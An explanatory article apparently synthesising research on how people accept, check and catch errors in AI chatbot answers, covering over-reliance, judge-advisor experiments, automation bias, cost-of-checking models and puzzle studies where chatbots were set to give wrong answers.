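# Deference to AI answers on hard questions, and whether users catch reasoning errors in conversation

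## Accepting an AI answer, checking it and catching its errors

AI chat systems answer questions in fluent prose, often with reasons, and users must decide what to do with the answers. Researchers study how often people adopt these answers, how often they notice errors, and how conversation with the system affects their judgement. Much of the vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from research on cockpit automation and on advice between people.

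Suppose a man who needs a heart operation pastes two hospitals' results for the past ten years into a chat window and asks which is safer for him. At North, 190 of 10,000 patients died; at South, 410 of 10,000 died. The model answers that North is safer because its death rate is less than half of South's, and sensibly explains why a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is wrong because it ignores the patients' risk levels, which are also in the figures he pasted. Nothing in the answer's tone reveals the error. Among low-risk patients, 90 of 9,000 died at North (1%) and 10 of 2,000 died at South (0.5%). Among high-risk patients, 100 of 1,000 died at North (10%) and 400 of 8,000 died at South (5%). On these figures, South is safer for both groups, and its overall death rate is higher only because it treats more high-risk patients.

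He can accept the answer and book at North. He can ask a follow-up question, such as whether the comparison allows for how ill the patients were, which may expose the mistake or produce a fluent defence of it. He can check elsewhere, by doing four divisions himself or asking his cardiologist. He can also reject the answer and go with his own hunch, or suspend judgement until he knows more. The verification cost is the time, effort and knowledge it takes to find out whether an answer is right. Someone who knows that pooled rates can mislead needs only a minute with a calculator, but the verification cost is much higher for someone who has never heard of the problem, which is one reason why accepting an answer unchecked can be reasonable.

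### Four outcomes and their rates

Users may ask further questions or check an AI answer before deciding whether to accept it, but most experiments record only the decision. There are four possible outcomes if we exclude suspended judgement, because users can accept or reject an answer that is either right or wrong.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
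| **AI answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error caught, if the user saw that it was wrong |

The acceptance rate is the share of all AI answers that the user adopts, right or wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the user recognises as wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, uses the term over-reliance for accepting a wrong answer and under-reliance for rejecting a right one. It adds that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance, although researchers have studied it less.

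It is hard to observe whether someone has recognized an error, so many studies use a proxy, such as how often people override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of trials when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one. Such counts include people who overrode the advice for a bad reason and exclude those who suspected an error but followed the advice anyway.

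### Two users and 100 answers

In a hypothetical example, two users see the same 100 AI answers, 80 of which are right. User A accepts 75 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. User B is more suspicious and accepts 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. When either user rejects an answer, they work on the question alone and get it right half the time. For simplicity, the example counts every rejected error as caught.

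| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 75 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 15 | 5 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 65% |
| Catch rate | 25% | 75% |
| Answers rejected | 10 | 35 |
| Correct after rejecting | 5 | 17.5 |
| **Correct in the end** | **80** | **77.5** |

B catches three times as many errors as A but ends up with fewer correct answers, because B also rejects 20 right answers and recovers only half of them. A gains nothing from checking, because accepting all 100 answers unread would also give 80 correct. A user who rejected every answer would catch every error but finish with only 50 correct.

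Accuracy is therefore different from catch rate, and which user is more accurate also depends on how often they get rejected questions right and how often the AI is right. If both users got 80% of rejected questions right, B would lead by 88% to 83%; at 60%, they would tie. Now suppose the AI's accuracy changes, with the rest of the example unchanged, so that each user still accepts the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones. B wins by 62.5% to about 54.7% on questions where the AI is right half the time, but A wins by about 92.7% to 85% where it is right 95% of the time. Many experiments plant errors or pick questions on which the AI fails, so a habit that raises accuracy in them may lower it in ordinary use. A user can also be highly accurate because the model is usually right, even if they would accept most of its errors.

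The acceptance rate is even less informative by itself. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. The final accuracy is 100% if the person overrides exactly the wrong recommendations and corrects each one, but 33.3% if every override falls on a right recommendation.

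Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from it. Reliance loss is the accuracy a person loses by going with the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss is the accuracy lost by going with it in the wrong cases. Their benchmark is a rational decision-maker who has the same information as the participant. A cruder benchmark, a perfect sorter who knows which answers are right, is enough for A and B. The sorter accepts the 80 right answers, gets half of the other 20 right, and ends with 90. A sorter who had to accept 90 answers, as many as A, would end with 85, and one who could accept only 65, as B does, would end with 82.5.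 A therefore loses 5 by accepting too much and another 5 by poor sorting. B loses 7.5 by accepting too little and the same 5 by poor sorting, so B's whole deficit against A comes from rejecting too much.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar result. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people did not override wrong advice more often when given explanations, so the overall gain does not show that they became better at spotting errors.

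### Trust, reliance and deference

These rates don't show why a person accepted an answer. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that covers machinery such as autopilots and ship navigation systems, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but doesn't determine, since an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or decide that engaging it isn't worth the effort. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI advisors, treating trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and reliance as acting on the advice.

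People's stated trust in an AI system differs enough from their behaviour to spoil studies that measure only one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' questionnaire answers about trusting and relying on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and argue that trust scores are a poor guide to whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

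Deference is narrower than reliance. A person defers when they adopt the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without forming their own judgement on the question. The heart patient who books at North because the model named North has deferred. If the model had named South, and he had done the divisions and found that it was right, he would have accepted its answer without deferring. He can also defer while trusting the model very little, if the hospital wants his decision by noon. Lange (2025), in the philosophical paper *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes between letting an AI's output replace one's own reasons and weighing it alongside them. Lange calls both deference. Only replacement is deference in the strict sense, but an acceptance rate does not separate the two.

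### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers need to know what a person thought before the AI answered to distinguish reliance from mere agreement. The judge-advisor experiment records this by having a participant, the "judge", answer a question, see an advisor's answer, and then choose whether to revise. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, early versions used human advisors and asked for quantities such as the year the Suez Canal opened; later ones used an AI advisor.

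With numerical answers the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate towards an advisor's, from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it outright). Someone who guesses 1850, hears 1870 and settles on 1856 has moved 6 of 20 years, a weight of 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. Going halfway would usually be sensible when two people have made independent estimates, so people generally give advice too little weight, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting.

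Questions with discrete answers need a different measure, and the choice of measure changes the results considerably. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which either the person or the AI was initially right, but not both, and measures whether the person switched. If both gave the same answer, nobody can tell whether the AI had any influence. Raees and Papangelis lay out all eight combinations of right and wrong for the person's initial decision, the advice and the final decision, and show that researchers classify some of them differently. For example, the traditional view counts someone who was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong as over-relying on the AI, while the newer view excludes this case because it requires an initial disagreement.

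Studies also use different denominators, so their error rates can't always be compared directly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of human teams answering quiz-style questions with two AI helpers, reports over-reliance of 1.7%, meaning that teams that started with the right answer gave it up because of the AI 1.7% of the time. Over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. Under-reliance was 3.9%, the share of chances to benefit from correct help that teams missed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants failed to override about 60% of wrong advice. That figure isn't comparable with the 1.7% because it is a share of all wrong advice rather than of cases where people started with the right answer.

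Participants answered before seeing any advice in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Chatbot users usually see the AI's answer first and may never form their own. Experiments also tend to give advice on every question, whereas chatbot users choose what to ask, presumably often the questions where they feel least sure. They can ask the model for reasons, object, or leave without deciding, while experiment participants typically see one piece of advice and must give a final answer. Committing to an answer first probably makes people more inclined to defend it, so this judge-advisor design may well understate how readily people adopt AI answers in everyday use. It is still the cleanest way to measure influence, because chat logs don't show what users would have answered alone.

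### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment from before the chatbot era in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments. Skitka's team told the aided group that the aid could fail but the instruments never did. On six occasions the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. On six others it failed to prompt them about an event, and they missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 in the group without an aid.

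Yet the aided students responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68. They were type A users, more accurate in total but worse at catching the machine's mistakes. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Professional pilots' stated views similarly differed from their behavior. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that virtually all of them shut down an engine in a simulator after a false fire message, then said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In medicine, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% when the alerts were correct and increased them by 86.6% when they were incorrect.

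Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm even though it outperforms a human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of it. In the main design, participants forecast how well business-school applicants would later do. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each one. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

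Later meta-analyses suggest that neither aversion to AI nor preference for it is general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments and found a slight average aversion to AI (a standardised difference of −0.21) that varied strongly with context. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* summarises a separate meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI where they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for a personal touch.

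The older experiments also differed in whether people were shown the errors. Dietvorst's participants saw exactly where the model had been wrong, then chose one forecaster for a whole series of questions. Skitka's students had to find each error themselves, using gauges available to them, while keeping a simulated aircraft on target. Someone reading a chatbot's answer is mostly in the students' position, because the error can be found, as it could in the hospital figures, but nobody points it out.

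## Question difficulty and the choice to accept or check

A question can be hard in three ways that matter to someone deciding whether to accept or check an AI's answer. The user may be unable to answer it alone, may expect the AI to struggle with it, or may find the AI's answer hard to check. A question is often hard in one of these ways but not the others.

Few people can quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but if a chatbot offers 83 and 97, they can check the answer with one multiplication. An obscure fact can be much harder to check. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* had to say which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but several sources wrongly credit Asian elephants, which became more famous after a 2006 study. Someone without a source can't check the answer by thinking harder,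 and a search may turn up sources that confirm the wrong one.

Other questions are easy for people to answer and check but hard for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 of them. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Anyone looking at the photograph can count them, yet models from more than one company answered incorrectly. Users would probably not expect such errors from systems that prove new theorems. The AI's actual chance of error determines how often accepting its answer is a mistake, but users can only decide whether to check based on their own estimate of that chance.

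### Questions the user finds hard

People take more advice on tasks they find hard. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) supports this by citing earlier research on advice between people, including Gino and Moore (2007). Three online experiments from before the chatbot era, with a combined 1,500 participants, found the same for advice from algorithms. They used the judge-advisor design, and participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. The advice was labelled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people.

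In the first experiment, the weight of advice was about 0.15 higher on hard photographs than on easy ones. The increase was about 0.04 larger when the advice was labeled as coming from the algorithm, and this small difference appeared in all three experiments. The advice in the first two experiments was always the true count, so people improved their estimates by relying on it when they were unsure. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true count, and participants gave it less weight.

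*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports a similar pattern for choices between discrete options. Participants made a visual judgement and then saw advice from another person or a computer algorithm. When the advice contradicted them, they reversed their choice 29.5% of the time. Reversals were more common on harder trials and when the first choice had been wrong, so participants were not deferring only because the task was hard.

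Few experiments vary question difficulty when a language model gives the advice. Most of the evidence relates people's confidence to what they did next. In about half of cases in *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams had no answer or were not confident in the one they had. They adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of these cases. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. The teams were partly deferring, but they also used judgement. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later, which would not happen if they adopted answers blindly.

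Tamura and colleagues asked 130 people in Japan, 56 of them young adults and 74 aged 65 or over, to judge two versions of the trolley problem. In one, pulling a switch kills one person to save five; in the other, the participant would have to push a man off a footbridge. ChatGPT then argued against each participant's decision. About 32% reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. Participants were more likely to reverse a judgement if they had found it difficult or were less confident in it. General trust in AI made no detectable difference. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so nobody can say whether the reversals were over-reliance. Participants also rated the difficulty themselves, and people who find moral questions hard may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

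In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment that did not involve a language model, some participants saw an AI's advice automatically and others saw it only if they requested it. Those who requested advice followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure. People who did not ask avoided some of the AI's errors but missed some of its correct advice, so letting people choose did not significantly change overall performance. Chatbot users also choose when to ask, so they may adopt answers more often than most experiments suggest.

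People may quickly accept an AI's answer to a hard question without having any special trust in AI. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that difficult tasks and tight deadlines push people towards shallow thinking even when no AI is involved. To tell whether this or trust in AI explains the acceptance, an experiment would need a comparison group that uses human advice or a reference book. It would also need to measure how hard the questions are for the AI, separately from how hard they are for people. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of language-model support, sorts general-knowledge questions into easy and difficult by whether more than 60% of people answered them correctly in earlier testing. This is a sensible measure of difficulty for people, but both groups of questions may be equally easy for a language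 model.

### Questions the user thinks are hard for the AI

*The Decision to Verify* provides the most direct evidence on users' opinions of the AI. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen. The researchers made the chatbot right on three and wrong on three, in a random pattern. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. After each question, participants rated how difficult it had been for the chatbot.

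Participants' ratings of how hard a question was for the chatbot predicted whether they agreed with it better than the correctness of its answer did. The odds of agreeing were about 84% lower when the rating was one standard deviation higher. They were about three times as high when the chatbot's answer was right as when it was wrong. Scepticism multiplied the odds of a correct final answer by about 2.5 when the chatbot was wrong, but cut them by nearly 80% when it was right. Over all the questions, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot did slightly worse.

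The chatbot was wrong half the time in this experiment, so scepticism helped more than it would with a more accurate chatbot. It is also unclear whether the doubts caused the disagreement. Participants gave their ratings after choosing an answer, and those who had just rejected the chatbot's answer may have concluded that the question was hard for it.

The chatbot's tone also affected agreement. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The estimated effect was almost as large for right answers (0.66 compared with 0.72 on the model's scale) but just missed statistical significance, so warmth may raise the acceptance rate in general. The paper treats warmth as a route to over-reliance because the effect was significant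 only for wrong answers. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, and only seven participants mentioned it when explaining how they had decided whom to believe.

People can judge an AI's weaknesses fairly well if they see how it performs. In another part of the quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel*, AI teammates could answer on the team's behalf and lose points for wrong answers, but teams could mute an AI before the next question. After the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. Teams muted their AIs up to 30% more on subjects where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and these teams gained 79% of what they would have with perfect foresight. However,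 they had an advantage over most chatbot users because they soon learned whether each answer was right.

Visible errors might also affect people's opinions of an AI differently depending on how hard the task is. Researchers describe AI abilities as a "jagged frontier" because AI systems fail on some tasks that people find easy and succeed on others that people find hard. An error on an easy task is more surprising, so it might put people off more. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 participants. Each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to a branching diagram of seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

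Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth.

Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People bid an average of $0.23 after seeing errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after seeing errors on hard tasks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger difference. They suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of errors if it is easy to notice, as both patterns were in this study.

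Participants may also have learned something that the average bid doesn't show. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid less on those and more on complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. Easy errors also lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than hard errors did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

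Participants reacted weakly even to the number of errors. A chance at $0.50 is worth $0.45 with a tool that succeeds nine times in ten and $0.25 with one that succeeds half the time, a difference of $0.20, but bids differed by only $0.06. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their skill may have held down the higher bids.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. This would fit the bidding results if people mostly form a rough overall impression of how good a tool is and pay less attention to which tasks it fails. Such an impression is of limited use in deciding whether to check a particular answer.

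### Answers that are hard to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues varied how hard it was to check an AI's answer in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When participants saw only the suggestion, over-reliance rose from easy to medium mazes and was highest on the hardest, which were 50-by-50 grids. Participants had to solve the maze to check a bare suggestion, so harder mazes also made the suggestion harder to check.

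The researchers then drew the AI's proposed route on the maze. A wrong route always passed through a wall somewhere, so participants could check it by following the line. Showing the route reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes but made no clear difference on easy and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, left, up, right" contained the same information but took a lot of work to follow, and people given them accepted as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. In a small follow-up with 15 participants, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Raising the reward for a correct answer from $0.01 to $0.50 also lowered over-reliance.

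Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is often a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. The maze tests this unusually well because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that anyone could recognise. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such flaw, as in the hospital comparison, where all the arithmetic was correct.

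Checking was much less effective in *The Decision to Verify*. The number of ordinary websites that participants visited did not predict whether they got the answer right. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, a participant who searched for the second most plant-rich country in South America could easily find Venezuela, the chatbot's wrong answer, on Wikipedia, although more recent figures favour Colombia. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways. For people who used ordinary searches, checking took modest effort but was unlikely to reveal an error.

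### When it makes sense to accept without checking

These two quantities, the cost of a check and its chance of success, can make it reasonable to accept an answer even when the AI is fairly likely to be wrong. If we ignore false alarms, in which a check leads someone to reject a right answer, checking pays when

chance the AI is wrong × chance the check reveals it × value of correcting it > cost of checking

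Suppose a user asks an easy question and a hard one, and correcting an error in either answer is worth 10. The units could be pounds or minutes saved, as long as the effort of checking is measured in the same units.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the AI is wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance the check reveals an error | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of a correction | 10 | 10 |
| Expected gain from checking | 0.8 | 0.4 |
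| Cost of checking | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Better choice** | **Check** | **Accept** |

The AI is twice as likely to be wrong on the hard question, but the user should check only the easy one. Checking the hard question has half the expected benefit and takes four times the effort. It would be worthwhile only if a correction were worth more than 50, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 50 = 2. This could be true of a medical or legal decision, but probably not of most questions people ask out of curiosity.

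The hard check is not worth the effort, mainly because the user would probably miss the error. Even if the AI were certain to be wrong, the expected gain from checking would be 1 × 0.2 × 10 = 2, which only equals the effort required. A user who knew the AI was wrong would have no reason to accept the answer either, and should look for a better source or leave the question open.

False alarms strengthen the case against checking hard answers. Suppose the check leads the user to reject one right answer in ten, with a loss of 10 each time. The AI is right 80% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, twice the expected gain of 0.4. The user would do better not to check, even if checking took no time or effort. This scenario is plausible, because people in *The Decision to Verify* rejected many right answers when they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot.

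Corrections also take work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a worker who detects an AI error must redo the task. The rule above should therefore subtract this work from the value of a correction. If redoing the easy task reduces that value from 10 to 6, the expected gain from checking falls to 0.1 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 needed to justify the check.

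In this model, the worker also chooses how thoroughly to check. More checking catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before and is at least as burdensome. The worker should stop when a little more checking would no longer be worth the added effort, so a quick look can be worthwhile when a full check is not. However, the person who bears the burden of checking may not be the one who suffers from an error. An employee may reasonably skip a check that the employer or a customer would want done.

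The maze studies suggest that people respond to effort and rewards in the direction the rule predicts, but many people seem to apply a fixed habit instead of weighing each question. Of the 199 participants in *The Decision to Verify*, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 did so on none. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were somewhat more likely to visit these sites, but general trust in chatbots was a much stronger predictor, and the particular question made practically no difference. A fixed habit could be rational here, because all six questions were similar, each was worth only £0.10, and deciding which answers to check also takes effort. But it will serve people badly when they move between questions that differ greatly in stakes or in the AI's reliability.

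### What users don't know about the AI's accuracy

The rule requires an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong on the question at hand, and users rarely have a good one. How hard a question is for people can be a poor guide, because AI models may find different questions hard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, four people tried each of 315 candidate questions without tools, and Kelly and colleagues compared their accuracy with that of 18 models on the questions in the final benchmark. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76% correct) and best on visual ones (84%), while the models did best on the mathematical group (98%) and worst on the visual group (83%).

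The reversal also appears when the questions are split into 19 types. Across these types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest types. Agreement among people also did not predict whether the models would get an individual question right. Models got 89% right on questions that all four people had solved and 93% on those that only three had solved.

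Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that looked easy for people, and kept only those that at least one model had got wrong in testing. This selection makes how hard questions are for people and how hard they are for AI look less related than they probably are across everyday questions, where AI may well still make more errors on harder problems. But the results do undermine the inference that an answer must be right because the question is easy.

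Trying the AI on a similar question may not help much either. The benchmark groups its questions into sets of four that require the same skill, with small changes such as different names or a different layout. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 attempts at the other three versions were wrong. A user who had tried one of those three would have had little warning that the AI might fail the fourth.

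The best current models are very accurate even on these questions. The top five got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt. If a user's easy question has a 3% chance of error and the other figures in the table stay the same, the expected gain from checking is 0.03 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.24, less than half of the 0.5 that the check takes. Checking is not worthwhile once the chance of error falls below 6.25%. As models improve, a user who follows the rule will check fewer answers, including answers to easy questions, and will let through a larger share of the errors that remain.

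Some questions can be well worth checking even when the average error rate is low. Suppose someone asks 100 easy questions, with a 1% chance of error on 90 of them and a 41% chance on the other ten. The average is 5%, so a user who knows only the average should check nothing. Someone who could pick out the ten would gain 0.41 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.28 from each check, less the 0.5 it takes to check. A reliable warning about the ten risky answers would therefore help the user who knows only the average far more than general advice to be careful.

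The user must also estimate whether a check would succeed, which may be harder still. Rereading the model's argument would not reveal the error to the heart patient unless he knew to ask about the patients' risk levels. He might still think rereading is a good check, since the argument is clear and the figures are in front of him. The users least likely to find an error may therefore also be the least able to tell that they would miss it.

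### Leaving the question open

The rule compares checking with accepting, but a user can also suspend judgement. On the hard question above, the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 10 more than a wrong one. If acting on a right answer gains 5 and acting on a wrong one loses 5, accepting is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 on average, which is better than the zero from doing nothing. But if a right answer gains only 1 and a wrong one loses 9, accepting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the user should leave the question open rather than accept. Correcting an error is worth 10 in both cases, so the rule gives the same result in both and doesn't show when suspending judgement is better than accepting.

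Whether it is reasonable to defer to an AI on a hard question depends on what happens to people who give no answer. In the advice part of the game in *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams earned points for correct answers, with no stated penalty for wrong ones. A team with no idea had nothing to lose by adopting an AI's suggestion, so the 96.3% adoption rate reflected a good strategy. Outside a quiz, a wrong answer is often worse than none, but people seem reluctant to act on this when AI is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people suspended judgement less often when they could ask an AI.

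Someone who defers whenever they don't know the answer will never suspend judgement, even when a mistake would do serious harm. For example, a heart patient would gain little from choosing a hospital today and could lose a great deal by choosing the wrong one. Unless his operation is urgent, he can wait a few days and ask his cardiologist.

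## Wrong answers accepted without scrutiny

Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured how people respond to wrong answers from a chatbot. One used puzzles whose answers anyone can check in seconds, and the other used film questions that most people could neither answer nor check. Both teams made the AI give wrong answers much more often than current chatbots usually do.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

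*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the correct answer is 5 cents. The study used seven puzzles of this kind, reworded so that fewer people would recognise them.

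Across three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on puzzles, some alone and others with a ChatGPT window beside each puzzle. Those with ChatGPT could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed the final answer themselves. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those who could use it opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they asked it about a puzzle, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

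These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the effect was larger when people did consult it. If having the chat available made no difference when it went unopened, consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered accuracy by about 27 points when its answer was wrong. The assumption is plausible because, in the later experiments, people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without it.

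Right AI answers raised accuracy more than wrong ones lowered it, so participants with AI solved more puzzles on average (about 51%) than those without, even though the AI was wrong half the time. At these rates, the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold is this low only because people working alone do badly on these puzzles. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave instead emphasizes that a wrong answer leaves you "worse off than you would have been without the AI".

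Access to AI raised confidence more than accuracy. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at an average of 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it, and ratings did not fall detectably when more of the AI's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. Confidence was again higher with AI (82.2 compared with 77.5), and it was about the same whether the AI was set to give right or wrong answers. Even so, people who were 10 points more confident had 22% higher odds of being correct.

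Some people were much more likely than others to follow a wrong answer. In the first experiment, the odds of following one were about 3.5 times as high for participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI. The odds were 77% lower for those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so the experiment may have influenced the ratings. The intelligence result may have little to do with willingness to check, because anyone who can solve a puzzle will see that the tempting answer is wrong.

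### What the 80% and 73% figures measure

Press coverage gives both 80% and 73% as the rate at which people accepted wrong answers. In the first experiment, participants followed the AI on 79.8% of the puzzles where they opened the chat and got a wrong answer. Across all three experiments, the rate was 73.2%, which includes participants who were under time pressure or whom the researchers paid for accuracy. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw rounds the 79.8% up to "over 80%".

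Both figures are shares of puzzles, not of people. Digital Today reported 73.2% as the share of chatbot users who accept wrong answers, but the same participant could accept one wrong answer and reject the next. The figures also exclude puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. In the first experiment, participants consulted the AI on 52.8% of all the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles.

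The rates also don't measure how many errors the AI caused. Its wrong answer was always the one people tend to reach on their own, and participants without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents, asked the chatbot and read "10 cents" is counted as accepting its error. On the estimate above, consulting the AI when it was wrong added about 27 errors per 100 consultations, so roughly two thirds of the 80 acceptances may be mistakes that people would have made anyway.

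### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Half of the 485 participants in the second experiment had 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle, which served as the baseline. On that puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

Under time pressure, people who opened the AI chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the AI was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. People who rarely or never used the chat solved 34.0% under the same pressure.

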